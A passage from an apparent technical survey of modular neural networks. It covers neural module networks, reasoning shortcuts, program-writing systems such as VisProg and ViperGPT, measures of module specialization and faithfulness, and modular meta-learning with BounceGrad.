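Without pairs, `find` marked the longest field goal for questions about the longest and the shortest for questions about the shortest. Pairs for maximums and counts barely changed this, because `find` could satisfy the new loss by marking the longest field goal for both members of a pair. Adding minimums ruled this out, since no single field goal is right for both the longest and the shortest. In 2015, Andreas and colleagues had expected the same pressure, created by shared weights, to make each module specialize. The experiment shows that sharing weights is not enough if the module's input indicates which kind of question is being asked.

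The pairs also helped with new layouts. On questions that apply a maximum or minimum after a filter, a combination missing from the training data, answer F1 rose from 55.6 to 62.3, compared with 59.3 for MTMSN. On complex arithmetic, it rose from 29.5 to 47.2, compared with 44.1 for MTMSN. The test sets were small, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the leads over MTMSN could be noise. Supplying the correct layouts raised the scores to 71.5 and 54.7, so some of the remaining errors came from wrongly predicted layouts.

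Better modules can also reduce the need for a direct route to the answer. In *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave the text network modules for addition and subtraction and improved its F1 by 17.7% on a subset of DROP.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Gupta concludes from these studies that a compositional structure is not enough to produce compositional processing. End-task supervision rewards any combination of module outputs that leads to the right answer, and expressive modules can produce many such combinations. Each remedy in the 2020 study rules out some of these combinations by restricting what a module can compute or receive, or by adding information about what it should output.

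Restricting the modules does not always solve the problem. Suppose a network assigns a digit to each of two handwritten numerals, and a fixed rule adds the digits. If the training data contain only the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, the network can classify 0 as 1, 1 as 0, and 2 as 1 and still get every training answer right, because 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2. The addition rule has no parameters and adds correctly, but the network misclassifies all three digits and would output 1 for 1 + 2.

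Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as an assignment of concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In its experiments, concepts learned this way failed when they were reused in a new task, such as multiplication. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that whether shortcuts exist depends on both the rules and the data. In the digit example, adding 1 + 2 = 3 to the training data would rule out the false reading.

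Shortcuts have proved hard to eliminate. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss the limits of two remedies, labeling the concepts directly and requiring the network to reconstruct its input from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) still treats the problem as a central challenge, because models with nearly perfect accuracy may attach the wrong meanings to their concepts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds that a model can satisfy a logical rule trivially, without learning the concepts in it.

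More recent measures of faithfulness mostly concern models that describe their reasoning in words rather than networks of named modules. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) scores whether each step in the description agrees with the picture, since a model can reach the right answer through steps that do not. Rahman et al. (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, also change the visual evidence and check whether the model's behavior changes with it. This addresses a gap in the 2020 measure, which gave a perfect score to a filter that did nothing if its input was already correct. Rahman et al. report that models with more faithful steps do better on unfamiliar data, a link Subramanian and colleagues had found for text but not for photographs.

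## Programs written by language models over pretrained vision models

In the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested, a find module could do the filter module's job because both learned from the same final answers. One way to prevent this is to use models already trained for separate tasks, without training them together. By 2022 such models could detect objects, match pictures with text and answer simple questions about photographs. Large language models could supply the layout by writing it as a short program.

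### VisProg and ViperGPT

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, in which GPT-3 writes the programs. The prompt contains example questions, each with a program written by a person, followed by a new question. GPT-3 then writes a program for the new question without receiving the image and without any change to its parameters. For GQA, Gupta and Kembhavi wrote programs for 31 questions and put up to 24 of these examples in a prompt.

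Each line of a VisProg program names a module, its inputs and a variable for its output. For example, `BOX1=Loc(image=IMAGE0, object='vehicle')` runs an object detector on a picture and stores the boxes it finds around vehicles. Some of the 20 modules are neural networks, such as ViLT, which answers questions about pictures. Others crop a picture, count boxes or do arithmetic. VisProg also collects the inputs and outputs of every step in an illustrated record, which Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale.

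*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gave the language model more freedom. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on code, writes ordinary Python, with loops and conditions. Its prompt lists each available function's purpose, inputs and outputs, along with some examples, but omits the functions' code. The `find` function runs a detector called GLIP, `simple_query` sends a question about the picture to a model called BLIP-2, and `llm_query` queries GPT-3 for outside knowledge.

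One of their pictures shows two children and a number of muffins, and the question is how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. With simplified variable names, the program and its intermediate results are:

```
muffins = image.find("muffin")       # 8 rectangles
kids = image.find("kid")             # 2 rectangles
answer = len(muffins) // len(kids)   # 8 // 2 = 4
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down. A person can check both counts against the picture, which is useful even when the answer is right. If the detector had found nine muffins, the answer would still have been 4, and only the muffin count would have shown the mistake.

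These are the main results from the two papers, in percent:

| System and test | With programs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VisProg, GQA | 50.5 | 47.8 (ViLT alone) |
| VisProg, NLVR2 | 62.4 | 76.3 (ViLT trained on NLVR2) |
| ViperGPT, GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 (BLIP-2 alone) |
| ViperGPT, OK-VQA (needs outside knowledge) | 51.9 | 45.9 (BLIP-2 alone) |
| ViperGPT, RefCOCO (find the object described) | 72.0 | 55.0 (GLIP alone) |

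The programs improved on the vision models they used, but did not match networks trained for a particular test, which reached 94.0% on RefCOCO. VisProg's 50.5% comes from a majority vote over five runs with different examples in the prompt, so each answer may come from several different programs, which makes it less interpretable than it looks. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, barely above ViLT, though a hand-picked set of examples reached 50.0%.

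### What separate training guarantees

Surís and colleagues wrote that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This is right in one sense, because GLIP cannot learn to do a later step's job. It is never trained on the final answers, and when a program uses it to find dogs, it receives only the word "dog" from the question.

A pretrained model can still be unfaithful by making mistakes. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) shows a standard detector marking baseball caps as helmets. The program records which rectangles the detector returned, but a person can't see why the detector chose them or why the language model wrote this program and not another.

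A program can also leave nearly all the work to one module. Because `simple_query` accepts any question in plain English, Codex may pass it most of the original question. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) measured how much of ViperGPT's performance came from BLIP-2. The original system used a different selection of modules for each dataset. When they gave it the full set every time, its average score on GQA and OK-VQA went from 8.7 points above BLIP-2's to 0.8 points below. They could not reproduce the original setup exactly, because the prompts for each task were not public. With BLIP-2 as the only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance on open-ended questions.

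Without BLIP-2 it kept 84% of its accuracy when a language model judged the answers, but under OK-VQA's own scoring, which looks for matching words, accuracy fell from 37.2% to 7.7%. Khandelwal and colleagues prefer the language model's judgments because word matching rejects "riding a horse" when the expected answer is "horseback riding". Their objection is fair, but the two results differ so much that I would not rely much on the 84% as evidence that the other modules can make up for the loss of BLIP-2.

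They also tested a version without code, in which a language model asked BLIP-2 one question at a time in English and then gave an answer. This version reached 92% of the comparable ViperGPT version's performance on open-ended questions and did better on both multiple-choice tests. Python made the reasoning explicit, but it seems to have contributed little to accuracy on these datasets.

### Which part is at fault

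When an answer is wrong, a person can check the intermediate results to decide which step failed. Researchers who have done this disagree about what causes most errors. Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 VisProg examples for each task. On GQA, wrong programs were the largest source of error, affecting 16% of the examples. On NLVR2, the two estimated that a better question-answering model could improve performance by up to 24%. *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks* (2023) also examined VisProg on 100 GQA questions, but found that the vision models caused most of the errors. In *VDebugger*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attributed 58% of errors to program logic. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) checked 100 examples from each of three datasets and found very few wrong programs.

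Better language models write better programs, which may explain part of the disagreement. Assigning blame is also partly a matter of judgment. In one of VisProg's failures, the detector did poorly when given the word "item" and better when given "kitchen appliance". One person might blame the detector, while another might blame the program for using such a vague word.

Replacing one part at a time gives a clearer answer. Marsili and Gkixoari trained a language model to write better programs, then trained the detector separately and ran the same programs with it. The scores, in percent, were:

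| System | 3D sizes and distances (Omni3D-Bench) | Counting (CountBenchQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Original program writer and detector | 37.5 | 68.6 |
| Trained program writer | 43.9 | 67.6 |
| Trained program writer and detector | 44.0 | 75.9 |

The programs limited performance on the 3D questions, and the detector limited performance on counting. This kind of diagnosis is a benefit of modularity, since it would be hard to replace just the counting ability of a monolithic network.

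The training method also avoids end-task supervision, meaning that it doesn't use the correct answers to the questions. A second language model rewards the program writer if the plan is sensible, covers the properties and relations in the question, and matches the code. The detector learns from bounding boxes that a multimodal model (one that takes both pictures and text) has checked. Each part therefore gets feedback on its own job. This feedback is imperfect, as the second language model agreed with human judgments 87% of the time on 100 outputs.

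### Right answers from wrong programs

Some errors never show up in the answers. Suppose the question is whether there is a dog to the left of the sofa, and the program checks only for a dog. It will be right whenever the dog happens to be on the left. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had two experienced programmers grade 100 programs that had produced correct answers. Only 77% were fully correct. (The abstract gives a higher rate of incorrect programs, 33%.)

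The remedy is to test each program on other pictures. A language model describes several scenes and gives the expected answer for each, and an image generator draws them. For the dog question, one scene might have the dog on the right, where the faulty program would wrongly answer "yes". The system writes five programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests. This raised the share of right answers that came from fully correct programs to 86%, even though annotators judged a quarter of the tests to be faulty.

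When a program crashes, many systems pass the question to an end-to-end model, a single network that answers directly. With one small language model writing the programs, Panagopoulou and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 35.1% without this fallback and 48.6% with it, so a substantial share of the correct answers came without a working program. *Towards Truly Zero-shot Compositional Visual Reasoning with LLMs as Programmers* (2024) reduced crashes from 12.8% to 4.8% of cases on RefCOCO, using ViperGPT's set of functions.

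### Whether people can repair the programs

Gupta and Kembhavi tested whether visual rationales help people get better results. People used them to see what had gone wrong, then reworded their instructions, for example by changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". F1 rose from 63.7 to 75.7 on a task of finding and naming things in pictures, and accuracy rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on image editing. Gupta and Kembhavi did not include a comparison group who reworded their instructions after seeing only the final result, so it is unclear how much seeing the intermediate steps helped.

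A stricter test would ask people to say whether a program is faulty and where. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) does this with workflows built from generative models. Participants have eight minutes to judge a workflow, pick the faulty step and choose a repair. But the study is designed to evaluate an automatic error report, and every participant can see the workflow, so it can't measure how much seeing the steps helps.

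Wu and colleagues automated the repair with VDebugger, which uses one model to read the value of every variable after each line and mark the faulty code, and another to rewrite it. In one example, the program had found two jacket colors but still answered that all the skiers' jackets were the same color. When the smaller of two language models wrote the programs, VDebugger raised the average score on six datasets from 51.7 to 53.6. Two debugging methods without special training lowered it to 51.4 and 48.7, so access to intermediate results was not enough by itself to improve the score. In VDebugger's training data, any program that gives the right answer counts as correct, but the grading by Panagopoulou and colleagues suggests that such programs are often faulty.

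### Programs compared with multimodal models

The early program-based systems now score lower than models that answer directly from the image. In tests by Marsili and Gkioxari, VisProg scored 17.8% on Omni3D-Bench with GPT-4o writing its programs, while GPT-4o scored 35.0% by answering directly. Their system, VALOR, scored 44.0%, but on counting it reached 75.9%, compared with 88.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

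VALOR's lead on 3D questions is plausible, because programs are well suited to measuring depth and then calculating a size. But the test had only 100 questions, and the direct-answer models dated from around 2024. VALOR also used a newer multimodal model, GPT-5-mini, to identify properties such as color. Marsili and Gkioxari left GPT-5-mini out of the main comparison because it might have been trained on the test questions, which is also a concern when VALOR uses it as a module.

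Newer systems increasingly combine programs or tool calls with a multimodal model. In *S-Agent* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a multimodal model plans the work and calls tools that locate objects in space, and it performs better than the same model without the tools. In *pySpatial* (2026), a program analyzes the scene in 3D, and a multimodal model then writes the answer from the program's output, the question and the original images. The program is still easy to inspect, but it no longer determines the answer, because the model can ignore its output.

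The programs may also become harder to read. Some recent systems write new tools for each question instead of choosing from a fixed library. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) points out that such code can hide coordinates inside variables and loops, so a reader loses track of where things are in the picture.

### Zooming in without looking

Other multimodal models can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture, then continue reasoning with the result. A crop can look like evidence for the answer even when it doesn't show the object in question. *CodeV* (2025) proposed measuring how often a correct answer comes with at least one crop that does show the object. *FaithEyes* (2026) reports that only about half of correct answers have such a crop.

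A crop that contains the right object may still have no influence on a model's answer. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop with one that either did or did not contain the object, then read the model's next response. Responses from the DeepEyes model described the object as visible in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. Responses from the *CodeV* model, which had been rewarded in training for zooming in on the right place, described the object as not visible in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. DeepEyes, CodeV and a third model used the cropping tool on more than 94% of questions, but it raised their accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and sometimes lowered it.

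Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are responsible, because rewarding a model for right answers does not train it to use the crop if it can answer without zooming. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on V\*, a test of finding small details. Over the same period, the rate at which it reported seeing absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. This is another case of end-task supervision making a visible step irrelevant, here within a single model.

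Their solution is to train mainly on questions where the right crop helps. At intervals during training, they compare the model's accuracy with and without the correct crop, and keep the questions where the crop improves accuracy by at least a set amount. They also reward the model for answering directly when it can do so reliably. The resulting model recognized whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, and its accuracy on V\* was 90.1%, up from 78.5% for the original model. The recognition test covers only what the model writes immediately after zooming, so a model could pass it and still base its final answer on the full picture.

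## Whether modules specialize when nobody assigns their jobs

In the program-based systems, each module had a known job before it was combined with the others. Many modular networks leave the division of work to training, so there are no assigned jobs to compare the modules' behavior with. Some researchers have therefore built small tasks with known parts to see whether the modules divide the work into those same parts.

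### Two sub-networks that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained a network made of two 100-neuron sub-networks, each of which received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other otherwise. A sub-network can do its share by recognizing its own digit and passing on a single bit for whether it is odd or even.

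Béna and Goodman connected each neuron to every neuron in its own sub-network and varied the number of connections between the two sub-networks. They measured how separate the sub-networks were with $Q$, the share of connections that are internal minus the share expected by chance. For example, a smaller network with 10 neurons in each sub-network has 2 × 100 = 200 internal connections (counting each neuron's connection to itself) and 200 possible cross-connections. If a tenth of the cross-connections exist, 200 of the 220 connections are internal, or 91%. The share expected by chance is half, so $Q$ is 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. With just one cross-connection in each direction, $Q$ is 200/202 − 0.50 = 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5.

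They measured specialization in three ways:

- They placed a layer of only five neurons between each sub-network and its output, trained the whole network, then retrained just the last weights to name one digit or the other. Without the narrow layer this test would be worthless, because even a sub-network with random weights retains enough of the picture for the last weights to recognize the digit.
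- They searched for the 5% of weights that were best at recognizing a given digit, and counted how many lay in each sub-network.
- They kept one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a sub-network's activity remained.

Each method gives a number $M$ for a sub-network's link to its own digit and another for its link to the other digit. The specialization score is

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

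A sub-network with 0.9 for both digits scores 0, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8.

The first and third methods showed specialization rising only above $Q = 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the cross-connections were in place. The second method showed it rising from the start, but not by much until $Q$ was around 0.4 (11% of the cross-connections). All three methods showed little or no specialization at $Q = 0.35$.

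The exact threshold probably depends on the task, so 0.49 is not a safe general rule. One percent of the cross-connections is still 100 in each direction, which can carry far more than one bit, so each sub-network may receive a good deal of information about the other's digit. Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because their task needs so little communication. The experiment still shows that two sub-networks can be well separated in a network's wiring and do much the same work.

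### Scarce resources and changing roles

In their 2025 study, Béna and Goodman varied other features of the network. Specialization was stronger when the modules had few neurons and few connections to each other. If both modules received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most, and the modules specialized when neither was large enough to recognize two digits alone. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognizing one was then nearly enough to identify the other.

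The output stage also affected specialization. In one design, each module produced an answer and the network used the more confident one. Often one module ended up making nearly all the decisions, which required information about both digits, while the other supplied information to it. This scores as weak specialization on the measures used. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying information are themselves separate jobs, although they are not the ones being measured.

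A module's role could change while the network processed a single example. With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When only one digit was visible at first, both modules began to specialize in it, and the second module shifted toward its own digit after that digit appeared. A label such as "recognizes the left digit" might therefore be accurate at only some steps.

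### Known rules and ideal routing

Mittal and colleagues tested networks with more modules, on data generated by a known list of rules. In the simplest version, an example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ for the rule that applies. The answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

If rule 1 adds the numbers and rule 2 subtracts the second from the first, the input (3, 1) gives 4 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2. Other versions used rules suited to attention layers and recurrent networks. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, from 2 to 32.

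They compared four kinds of network, all of which received the numbers and the label:

- a monolithic network
- a modular network, where each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determined how much each answer counted
- a label-routed network, where the weights of the modules depended only on the rule's label, but the network still had to learn them
- an ideally routed network, where the label directly selected a different module for each rule

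With enough capacity, the first three can all represent what the ideally routed network does, so if they perform worse, the cause is training.

Mittal and colleagues measured two ways for the division of labor to go wrong. Collapse means that some modules go unused. With $R$ equally common rules, and $p(m)$ as the average weight of module $m$, the score for the least-used module is

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

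A related score measures underuse across all the modules. Poor specialization means that knowing which rule applies says little about which module is active. One score for it is

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\,\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

where $p(m,r)$ is the joint probability of module $m$ and rule $r$. The sum is the mutual information between modules and rules, which is zero if they are unrelated. Lower is better for both scores. Four rules and four modules might give these results:

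| Division of labor | Collapse $C_W$ | Poor specialization $S_{IMI}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| All modules contribute equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles two rules and another is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows why measuring how evenly the modules are used is not enough. Two further scores measure specialization. Alignment is the distance between the table of module weights for each rule and the nearest table in which every rule has its own module. Adaptation measures whether module use shifts to match when some rules become more common than others.

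In about 20,000 training runs, the ideally routed networks usually performed best, and they learned faster. The ordinary modular networks usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well or sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, ideal routing helped more, but the learned division of labor scored worse on both collapse and specialization.

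The most striking case is the label-routed networks, whose routers only had to learn a table that gave each label its own module. These networks did somewhat better than the ordinary modular networks, but they still underused modules and were far from ideal specialization. Each module also received the label, so one module could learn several rules, and nothing in the loss discouraged this.

These results come from experiments with unlimited training data and generic training settings. Mittal and colleagues suggest that penalizing uneven use of the modules might help, and they leave open whether modularity would be more valuable when data are scarce.

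### What gates learn from simple pictures

Krishnamurthy and Watkins had tried such a penalty in *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021), while studying what each expert in a mixture learns. They define interpretability narrowly, as being able to trace an error to the gate or to a particular expert.

The first task was to classify points on a plane into six clusters, using two very simple experts. With training on the error of the blended output, the gate consistently gave each expert its own set of clusters. Three other training methods did not do this reliably, including the 1991 rule that makes each expert produce the whole answer alone. That is surprising, because the rule was meant to have a single expert handle each case.

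The division was no longer clean on a slightly harder task. With five experts and ten handwritten digits, the gate used only three experts and sent most of the pictures to one of them. It also divided the 7s and 9s between two experts. Krishnamurthy and Watkins then mixed six kinds of clothing with six digits, expecting the clothing and digits to go to different experts, but one expert ended up with both sandals and the digit 4.

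A better division did exist. They trained five experts on two digits each, froze them, and trained a gate to choose among them, which it learned to do. They then froze the gate and trained new experts from scratch. For comparison, they did the same with a gate from ordinary joint training. Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, report these average test errors from five runs:

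| Data | Division found by joint training | Division chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Digits and clothing | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The clean division was therefore better for accuracy as well, but joint training did not produce it. Part of the gain may come from the gate, because sending every digit to the right expert already narrows ten possible answers to two.

Krishnamurthy and Watkins suspected that experts favored early in training were crowding out the others, as can happen in sparse routing. When they gave one of two experts a higher learning rate, it received more of the examples throughout training and left the other with few. Adding a penalty for uneven use, as Shazeer and colleagues had done, spread the examples more evenly but did not divide them cleanly, and the 7s, for instance, still went to two experts.

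They also warn of the opposite extreme, where an expert gives the same answer to every input. The routing record is then perfectly readable, but the gate has done all the classification and the expert has learned nothing useful elsewhere.

### Rewarding specialization during training

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) propose two remedies. The first computes the gate's weights from the experts' responses to the picture, so the gate does not have to learn the division from the picture alone. This made the gate's choices more decisive without reducing performance, but every expert has to run during training. The second adds a penalty that pushes similar pictures toward the same expert and dissimilar ones toward different experts.

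Rossigneux and Haroun also add two objectives to training. One concentrates each input on a few blocks of neurons, and the other encourages different inputs to use different blocks. The blocks' activity came to correlate with image classes, and the network's accuracy stayed close to that of the unmodified network. The same objectives produced specialized blocks even when the whole layer remained active, which suggests that the competition mattered more than the sparse routing.

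Penalizing connections between parts has had less consistent results. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues found in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clusters in already trained networks were highly entangled. They report that networks they trained with a penalty on interactions between clusters learned smaller circuits that did not overlap. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but they may still lack a job that a person could name. Rossigneux and Haroun state that enforcing such clusters lowers accuracy and does not give the modules meaningful roles.

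### Functions that ordinary networks learn twice

If pressure during training can divide the work, useful modules might also form in networks that nobody divided. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for such modules among individual weights in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They froze a trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight. The mask had to preserve performance on one chosen function, such as addition, while a penalty encouraged it to remove weights the function didn't need. The remaining weights are the module for that function. The mask could not rescale weights, because that might have changed what the network computed.

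They looked for specialization, in which different functions use different weights, and reuse, in which the same function uses the same weights wherever the network performs it.

Ordinary networks showed some specialization. In a network trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers (keeping the last two digits of the result), the two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at the input and output. A feedforward network left with only its addition weights tended to add even when the input called for multiplication. Image classifiers had weights that mattered for only one class. Without the weights exclusive to airplanes, a classifier started labeling airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

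Reuse was a different matter. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute both $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder would have been enough. The table shows how often the networks got each sum right, in percent:

| Network and sum | All weights | Only the weights for $a + b$ | All except the weights for $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, $a + b$ | 100 | 100 | 20 |
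| Feedforward, $c + d$ | 100 | 1 | 94 |
| LSTM, $a + b$ | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| LSTM, $c + d$ | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The networks learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate sets of weights. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both pairs. The LSTM could have worked on the pairs one after the other, but it still learned two adders when it received them separately.

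They suggest that moving the data is the difficult part. To share an adder, a network has to bring $c$ and $d$ to it in the same form as $a$ and $b$. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry information also transform it, and training rarely finds weights that deliver both pairs in the same form.

Csordás and colleagues found similar duplication in networks trained on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. They took networks that could handle all the commands and trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other actions appeared in combinations. The weights the mask kept did much worse on combinations with "jump", although the same rules apply to every action. The full networks must have relied on weights specific to those combinations.

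A mask can partly create the function it is supposed to reveal, since a suitable mask can make even a random network perform well. Béna and Goodman checked for this in their weight measure, which uses a different masking algorithm, and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. The double-addition result is also less vulnerable to this problem than most, because removing one adder left the other nearly intact.

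This is an argument for imposing modules. A neural module network reuses the same find module wherever the layout includes it, which is the kind of reuse that ordinary training failed to produce. Spare capacity seems to be part of the problem in both kinds of network. When Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of tasks, it shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. Similarly, the modules in the two-digit experiment duplicated each other's work unless they were small.

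### Noise that favors separate channels

Qian and colleagues split ordinary networks into separate channels using a penalty that grew out of experiments with noise. In their main task, each of four outputs depends on just one of four inputs. With ordinary training, a fully connected network learned to solve the task by mixing the inputs in its early layers and separating them again later.

They then added random noise to each neuron during training. Noise of a constant size made no difference, but noise that grew with the neuron's activity split the network into four separate channels. For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error is

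$$\sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where $h_j$ is the activity of hidden neuron $j$, $W_{ij}$ is its connection to output $i$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise has a constant size and the activity drops out of the formula, so mixing the inputs costs nothing extra. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, a very active neuron with strong connections is expensive, and the network can save by keeping neurons quiet unless their own input requires them. Their penalty adds a similar expression directly to the loss, which had the same effect without any noise. The result depended on the type of neuron, and was weaker for neurons whose output levels off at high input.

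The method also located the boundaries between steps. When the task required mixing two of the inputs before computing the four functions, the network mixed them in the first layer and had separate channels in the later layers. When the mixing came last in the task, it took place in the last layer.

So a designer does not always need to draw the boundaries. Because finding them this way takes so much data when a task has many parts, however, Qian and colleagues also tested networks with channels built in. One task was to learn the bell-shaped function

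$$f(x_1, x_2) = e^{-2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)}$$

from examples where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign. Each input had its own module, and later layers combined the two results. In most runs, each module learned to square its input (up to scaling and a constant), and the network was nearly as accurate when the signs differed.

In two or three of 20 runs, the network found another solution. In its simplest form, each module squares its input but keeps the original sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.5 and the output is correct. For (0.5, −0.5), the signed squares cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of about 0.37. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so even with the correct wiring, modules can learn the wrong functions if the data don't rule them out.

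### Modules that do not line up with neurons

All of these tests look for modules among particular neurons or weights, so they can miss the kind that Saha and colleagues found in directions of joint activity. Suppose one neuron's activity is $x + y$ and another's is $x - y$. Removing either neuron damages the network's information about both $x$ and $y$. But the sum of the two activities depends only on $x$, and their difference only on $y$, so removing only the sum erases $x$ and leaves $y$ intact.

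Researchers searched for separate functions in three ways: by sorting neurons into groups, by rotating the space of activity, and by allowing more general linear transformations. In the recurrent network where two tasks had dissociated only along directions, rotation was enough to give a dissociation index of 0.37. A similar network with a different type of neuron scored 0.59 when neurons were removed, and up to 0.73 with directions. The type of neuron can therefore determine whether removing neurons reveals modules.

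Saha and colleagues also looked in a pretrained image model for one part that represents a picture's content and another that represents its artistic style. When each part was a group of neurons, the pictures closest to a given one in the "style" part were only 1.1 times as likely to share its style as those closest in the "content" part. When the parts were found with the general transformation, they were 16 times as likely. This is weaker evidence than the recurrent networks provide, because Saha and colleagues did not remove either part and check what the image model could no longer do.

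Their method can find separable parts without any change to the architecture, which reduces the need to impose modules. It requires someone to name two functions in advance and supply examples that distinguish them, so it is less useful when nobody knows what the parts of a task are. It also suggests that the networks in the experiments with two sub-networks may have separated their functions, but not along the boundary the designers imposed. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that by measuring only the modules they had wired, they may have missed specialized structures spread across both.

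## Modular meta-learning: finding reusable modules across many tasks

Training on a single task seldom leads modules to divide the work as a person would. Training on many related tasks can help, because a module that several tasks share has to work in all of them. In *Modular meta-learning*, Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2018) used this idea to learn modules for robotics problems, such as predicting how an object moves when a robot pushes it.

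In a neural module network, a parser can work out a layout from the question. A robot that has pushed an unfamiliar object a few dozen times has only its measurements, which do not show how to divide the prediction into parts. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (Mendez and Eaton, 2022) places modular meta-learning among the methods that receive no information about a task's structure and must search blindly for a layout each time.

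The modules are also unknown at the start, which creates what Alet and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. Search could find a layout if the modules were already good, and ordinary training could find the weights if the layouts were already right. Without either, comparing layouts is meaningless because the modules are untrained, and it is unclear what role each module should learn.

### Modules, layouts and the objective

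A task here is a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, such as many pushes of one object on one surface. Each task's examples are split into a training set and a test set. All tasks share a library of small networks $f_1, \dots, f_k$, whose combined weights are $\Theta$.

The designer also chooses a compositional scheme, which defines the possible layouts and the small changes that turn one into another. Some examples are:

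- a sum, $h(x) = f_i(x) + f_j(x)$
- a chain, $h(x) = f_i(f_j(x))$
- a weighted average, where some modules make predictions and others produce scores, which a softmax turns into weights
- a tree of modules, which can gain or lose branches during the search

For a sum or a chain, a small change means replacing one module with another from the library.

Let $e(D, S, \Theta)$ be the total error on the examples $D$ when the network uses layout $S$ and weights $\Theta$. The best layout for task $j$ is the one with the lowest error on its training set:

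$$S_j^* = \arg\min_S\, e(D_j^{\text{train}}, S, \Theta)$$

The weights should then make the error on the test sets as low as possible, with each task using the layout it chose:

$$J(\Theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} e(D_j^{\text{test}}, S_j^*, \Theta)$$

Using separate examples for the two steps matters because the training sets are small. A bad layout can fit a few points by luck, but it will usually do poorly on the rest. The objective therefore rewards modules whose layout can be chosen from a few examples and still work on new ones.

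When a new task arrives, the weights stay fixed and only the first step is repeated. A library of 20 modules allows only 210 sums of two, so a handful of examples may be enough to choose among them, even though that is far too few to train a network from scratch. Mendez and Eaton note that using one layout for all of a task's inputs also gives the network less room to overfit.

### How BounceGrad works

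BounceGrad, the training algorithm, starts with random weights and a random layout for every task. It then repeats four steps:

1. For each task, propose a small random change to the layout.
2. Compare the old and new layouts on the task's training set. Accept the change if it lowers the error. If it raises the error, accept it anyway with probability $\exp((e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}})/T)$, where $T$ is a number called the temperature.
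3. Take one gradient step on the shared weights, using a test example from each task and the task's current layout.
4. Lower the temperature slightly.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are a standard search method called simulated annealing. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search leave a layout that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

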